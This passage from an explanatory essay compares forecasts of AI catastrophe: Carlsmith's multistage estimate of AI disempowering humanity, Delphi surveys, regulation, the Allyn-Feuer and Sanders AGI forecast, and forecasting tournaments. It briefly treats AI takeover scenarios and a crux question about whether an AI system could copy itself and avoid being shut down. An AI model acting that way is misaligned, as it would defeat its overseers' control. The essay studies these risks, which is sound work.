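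These figures aren't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. A loss of $100 billion is a tenth of the damage his fourth stage requires, and humanity could recover from every example in the definition except perhaps permanent authoritarian rule. The figures also don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 areas each had a 10% chance, that chance would be 85% if the areas were independent and 10% if all 18 answers referred to the same disaster. Some areas overlap, since a weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a joint probability, and they warn against inferring one.

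The answer format may have raised the results. Fox and Clemen propose that people start by dividing probability equally among the options, which with five levels would give "catastrophic" a starting value of 20%. An expert who believed 2% but moved a quarter of the way towards 20% would write 6.5%. The study can't show how large this effect was, but an experiment with a different number of levels could.

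Saeri and colleagues mention two other possible causes of high answers: experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and these experts rated only the areas they specialised in. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as the deaths of 800 million people.

SaferAI's models can't show which figures are more realistic because they estimate average annual losses in particular scenarios. An average of $1 billion a year could mean losing $1 billion every year or $100 billion once a century, and only the $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average and recommend modelling extreme events separately. The Delphi forecasts run to September 2030, after which anyone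 can compare the ones about deaths and financial losses with what happened.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to set out how each systemic risk could lead to harm (Measure 3.3, on risk modelling). A separate measure asks them to estimate how probable and severe that harm would be. The risks include cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

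Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and researchers haven't agreed on what they are. The code also accepts qualitative estimates, so one developer could report a risk as "moderate" while another reports a probability distribution.

American state laws leave similar freedom. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A "catastrophic" risk in California can therefore involve thousands of times fewer deaths than one in the Delphi study. New York's RAISE Act requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

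Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probability estimates with requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the accident. These requirements are hard to enforce for AI because nobody can yet prove much about how a large AI model will behave.

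### Whether policy should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on such estimates. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. It could justify a probability by counting similar past cases or by deriving it from a well-tested theory. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no such theory, which leaves only personal judgement, and they consider that insufficient.

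Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions is weak evidence of skill with rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and then the second would look better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They recommend that governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks.

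One reply is that governments make this judgement even when they don't write it down. A government that leaves AI unregulated because extinction seems too speculative is treating extinction as unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal also needs numbers, since somebody has to decide how wide the range is. In the earlier example, a safety programme that costs 6 units and halves the risk of losing 100 is worthwhile only if the risk is above 12%, so it doesn't make sense "across the range" if the range includes 3%.

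This reply shows that some judgement of probability is unavoidable, but not that a particular figure is reliable enough to justify a law. Jackson and colleagues defend risk modelling more modestly. They say its aim is to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty rather than to predict the future perfectly, and that different decisions need different standards of evidence.

The newer methods partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection for cybercrime. There are past cases to count, and a model that predicts a tenfold rise in losses must be revised if later records don't show one. The objection still stands for existential catastrophe. SaferAI's method starts from the risk without AI, and a loss of control to AI has no such baseline. Wisakanto's bands can cover such events, but only because assessors choose a band by judgment. A Delphi study can collect more opinions and expose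 them to criticism, but it adds no observations of the event.

Officials could reasonably use these models to decide which safeguards to test first, because that requires only a rough ranking. They would need much better evidence to block the release of an AI system whose estimated risk was 1.1% when the legal limit was 1%.

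## How the estimate should change as stages come true

Some stages of a multistage estimate would probably happen years before the catastrophe, so people can check whether they have happened. When a stage happens, its probability becomes 100%. The probabilities of later stages stay the same, because they were already conditional on it. The table applies this to Carlsmith's six premises.

| Premises that have come true | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
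|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Timelines | 7.9% |
| Timelines and incentives | 9.9% |
| The above and alignment difficulty | 24.7% |
| The above and high-impact failures | 38% |
| The above and disempowerment | 95% |

Confirming the first two premises nearly doubles the estimate, but this doesn't mean the original 5.1% was wrong. In 2021 Carlsmith gave the timelines premise a 65% chance of being true. His estimate would rise to 7.9% if it was true and fall to zero if it was false. Weighted by their probabilities, those two outcomes average 5.1%.

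Someone who agreed with Carlsmith in 2021, accepts both premises now and still says 5% must have roughly halved the combined probability they give the last four stages. They could do this by cutting alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment by a fifth each, to 32%, 52% and 32%.

New evidence could justify such a cut. Suppose recent AI systems behave well, and this is 1.5 times as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty would then fall to 31%, and the total would fall from 9.9% to 7.6%. But a forecaster who lowers the probabilities of later stages without such evidence is either admitting that the earlier figures were too high or adjusting the probabilities to keep the total near a familiar number.

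Needing to raise the probabilities of later stages as the early ones come true is a sign of poor conditioning. In the two-worlds example, a forecaster who gave all six stages 60% would put the remaining risk at 13% after two had happened, when the right answer is 59%. That forecaster would probably want to raise the later probabilities, which should have been higher from the start.

When a stage comes true, people also learn when and how it happened. Carlsmith's later probabilities assume only that APS systems become feasible sometime before 2070. If that happens in 2026, the other premises have 44 years to come true, but if it happens in 2065, they have five. An early arrival also leaves less time for alignment research beforehand. Both effects are reasons to raise the later probabilities somewhat, while a slow and closely watched arrival would be a reason to lower them.

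### Carlsmith's first two premises in 2026

The timelines premise requires only that APS systems be possible and affordable to build. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner even if it has no long-term objectives and plans only when given a task. Current AI agents meet that definition because they take a goal, break it into steps and carry them out with software tools.

To count as strategically aware, a system should be able to work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It also has to use that understanding when it plans. Language models can discuss both questions sensibly, but it is harder to tell how much this knowledge affects their plans.

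The capability condition is the most demanding. A system has to outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power and be able to automate those tasks almost completely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 40.7% in about a year. On Cybench, which tests computer security skills, systems beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Those scores are a year old, and AI systems have improved a lot since then.

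Forecasting is another skill that would help anyone seeking power. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) found that the best human forecasters were still slightly ahead of the best AI systems, but predicted that AI would match them in about six months. A few top superforecasters were no longer confident that they could beat AI.

A reader can reasonably treat the timelines premise as true or very nearly true under Carlsmith's low bar. It would not yet be true under the stricter threshold he says he prefers, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some systems that meet the low bar pose little threat, though more capable ones may well follow before 2070, and this matters when a reader who counts the premise as true judges the risk of disempowerment.

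There is less doubt about incentives. Carlsmith's 20% doubt was that specialised systems might do the work instead, but developers are competing to build general agents. On OSWorld, which tests whether an AI system can operate a computer, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over roughly the same year. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That growth shows a strong incentive to build AI of some kind, and the competition to build agents shows that much of the demand is for systems that plan.

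The remaining doubt about definitions makes little difference to the total. Giving each of the two premises 95% instead of 100% lowers the total from 9.9% to 8.9%.

Carlsmith's report still includes his May 2022 estimate of above 10%. It would be wrong to double that too, because he gave no new stage probabilities with it. If he was already almost certain of the first two premises by then, their coming true would add almost nothing, but if he still gave them a joint probability of 52%, as in 2021, the updated estimate would be above 19%.

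### A ten-stage estimate for 2043

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of "transformative" AGI by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work at or below the cost of a human worker. They used the same method as Carlsmith, multiplying the probabilities of ten stages, but they estimated the arrival of a technology rather than a catastrophe. More than three years of evidence now bear on their inputs.

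| Stage | Probability, given the stages above | Evidence since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Supports a higher figure |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | Mixed |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | Somewhat favourable |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | Little that software tests can show |
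| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Supports a higher figure |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | Not prevented so far |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% | Not prevented so far |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% | Not prevented so far |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | Not prevented so far |
| A severe depression doesn't prevent it | 95% | Not prevented so far |

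Test results like those on FrontierMath support raising the probability of the algorithms stage. If computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would grow nearly 400-fold in five years. Nobody knows whether factories and power stations can sustain that growth, but the 46% estimate now looks low.

The evidence on learning is harder to interpret. Sanders argued that training is slow when a system has to act in the world, wait for the results and try again, and noted that self-driving cars have taken much longer to learn than teenagers do. Much of the recent progress has been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily. One would expect fast progress in these fields even if Sanders is right, so it is weak evidence about learning to manage a company or teach children to swim.

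80,000 Hours cites an analysis by Anders Cairns Woodruff that concludes that rising costs haven't driven AI's gains in capability. This makes the 16% stage look more likely, but the price of today's tasks may be a poor guide to the price of automating the hardest jobs.

Surviving the first few years without a derailment changes the total very little. If the dangers in the last five rows were spread evenly over twenty years, getting through the first three and a half years would raise the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to 45%, and the total from 0.40% to 0.47%. Setting algorithms and chips to 100% would raise the original total to 1.4%, and setting learning to 100% as well would raise it to 3.6%. Events could therefore push the estimate above the headline "less than 1%" fairly soon, but most of the remaining pessimism comes from the 16% assigned to a single stage.

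Sanders later roughly guessed 3% for 2053, and the original essay put the chance by 2100 at 41%. He described progress as an S-shaped curve and thought 2043, then twenty years away, might fall just before its steep part. If so, finding that AI is ten years ahead of schedule would raise the estimate for 2043 from 0.4% to around 3%. He also thought AGI itself was much more likely by 2043 than transformative AGI, so impressive test scores are only indirect evidence against his forecast.

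The essay's critics mainly questioned whether all ten stages were necessary. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI, and that this was among the most important considerations in forecasting it. He also objected that several stages can compensate for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, for example, and a more capable AI can work with clumsier robots. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring every one of them to be above average. The true chance is 50%, but the method gives about 3%.

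Sanders replied that the essay used conditional probabilities and had allowed for the links between stages. Conditional probabilities avoid assuming that the stages are independent, but they don't address Christiano's objection that AGI could arrive even if some stages failed. The essay did try to allow for that possibility in places. For example, its cost stage averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs.

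They also disagreed about how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders doubted that even a fourfold increase in the productivity of AI researchers would be "all that path-breaking", because experiments would still need time and computing power. By contrast, one article on 80,000 Hours' reading list says its author would radically shorten their timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model really had made the company's staff four times as productive.

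Another reader noticed that the essay had five stages for events that could delay AGI but none for events that could hasten it, such as an international race or an investment boom. Adding three of these at 5% each raised the total from 0.4% to 14.2%. Even at 1% each, the total would be about 3.3%. The authors' side called the change very reasonable and agreed that it led to much higher numbers.

The same reader questioned the 30% chance that war would prevent transformative AGI, much of which came from the danger to chip factories in Taiwan. That estimate was supposed to assume that chip production had already grown massively, and presumably spread to other places. The authors conceded in reply that the figure might be too high because they had been thinking of present-day factories. This is a clear case of forecasters failing to condition on an earlier assumption, and the reader found it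 without any new events.

### How the 2022 tournament forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a broader test, because many people answered the same questions. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined to include a fall in the world's population below 5,000. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among domain experts.

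After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among the experts it rose from 2% to 6%. In effect, these forecasters had stated in advance how they would update. If one person held both of the superforecasters' figures, they would imply at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070. If that person now thinks AGI by then is much more likely, their estimate of extinction should already be moving towards 1%.

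By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on four measures of AI progress. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
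| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast AI improves in general. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5. The results therefore support the experts' view of AI progress, but not overwhelmingly.

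The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts about as accurate as the other group across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

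The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, including extinction, were all close to zero. This is a weak test of who is right about AI, because the accuracy scores covered questions about hydrogen prices as well as AI benchmarks. The experts, who were more worried, would score better on the AI questions alone, but that comparison would rest on a handful of closely related results.

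Short-term accuracy also can't settle the matter for a more basic reason. Two people who agree about the early stages of a path but disagree about the later ones give the same probability to everything that has happened so far, so no record of early results can favour one over the other.

Early stages coming true can even favour the less worried side. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave his first two premises a joint probability of 72%, compared with his own 52%. If both premises have come true, the superforecasters predicted them better. Yet confirming them raises the superforecasters' overall estimate only from 1% to about 1.4%, while Carlsmith's rises from 5.1% to 9.9%. The superforecasters' success with the early stages doesn't show whether 5% was a good estimate for disempowerment.

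Forecasts of AI progress have since become more accurate, at least over short periods. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, with Cybench the main exception. These forecasts came from different people than the earlier ones and looked only about a year ahead, which is much easier than three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The fifth round of results, in February 2026, included a question about when AI would match superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that the institute's summary differs greatly from its full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. The question is about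 capability, though, and an AI that forecasts better than people could be either safe or dangerous.

### Looking for questions that test the later stages

In its adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change their minds about catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

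The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three credited the increased attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. In Carlsmith's terms, that is a reason to lower the probabilities of the later stages, where society's response matters most.

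Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Because both groups already expect such AI, its arrival would do little to bring their estimates of catastrophe closer together. If a catastrophe requires such AI, its arrival would raise the sceptics' estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13% and the concerned group's from 20% to 23%.

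The two groups differed over what would follow. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Much of their dispute about this century is about speed, because over the next thousand years the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%.

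One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The concerned group would become less worried if no such ability appeared, and the sceptics would become more worried if it did. But based on the participants' own figures, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between the sides by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

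A crux can be important to one person and still leave most of their uncertainty unresolved. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. If the event happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is still 25%. Learning whether the event happens is 5–10% as useful as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was about as useful as the one in this example.

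In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100, and then which further events would matter if those happened. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction estimate if it did or didn't happen. A question scored highly only if the forecaster thought the event reasonably likely and expected it to change their estimate a lot.

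Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The most informative question due by 2030 asked whether AI systems would take away important freedoms on a large scale, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It scored 3.55% on a scale where 100% would mean learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The best popular question scored 0.28%. Several of the popular questions were about capabilities, such as whether a machine would pass a version of the Turing test, which made them closer to Carlsmith's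 first premise than to his fourth or fifth. Concrete harms from AI made up 20% of the topics in the new questions and 7% in the popular ones.

A question can be nine times as informative as one that tells people almost nothing and still leave a lot unknown. The scores also come from only eight people, who made difficult forecasts very quickly and had to predict how their own views would change. When the first questions resolve in 2030, researchers can check whether the forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would.
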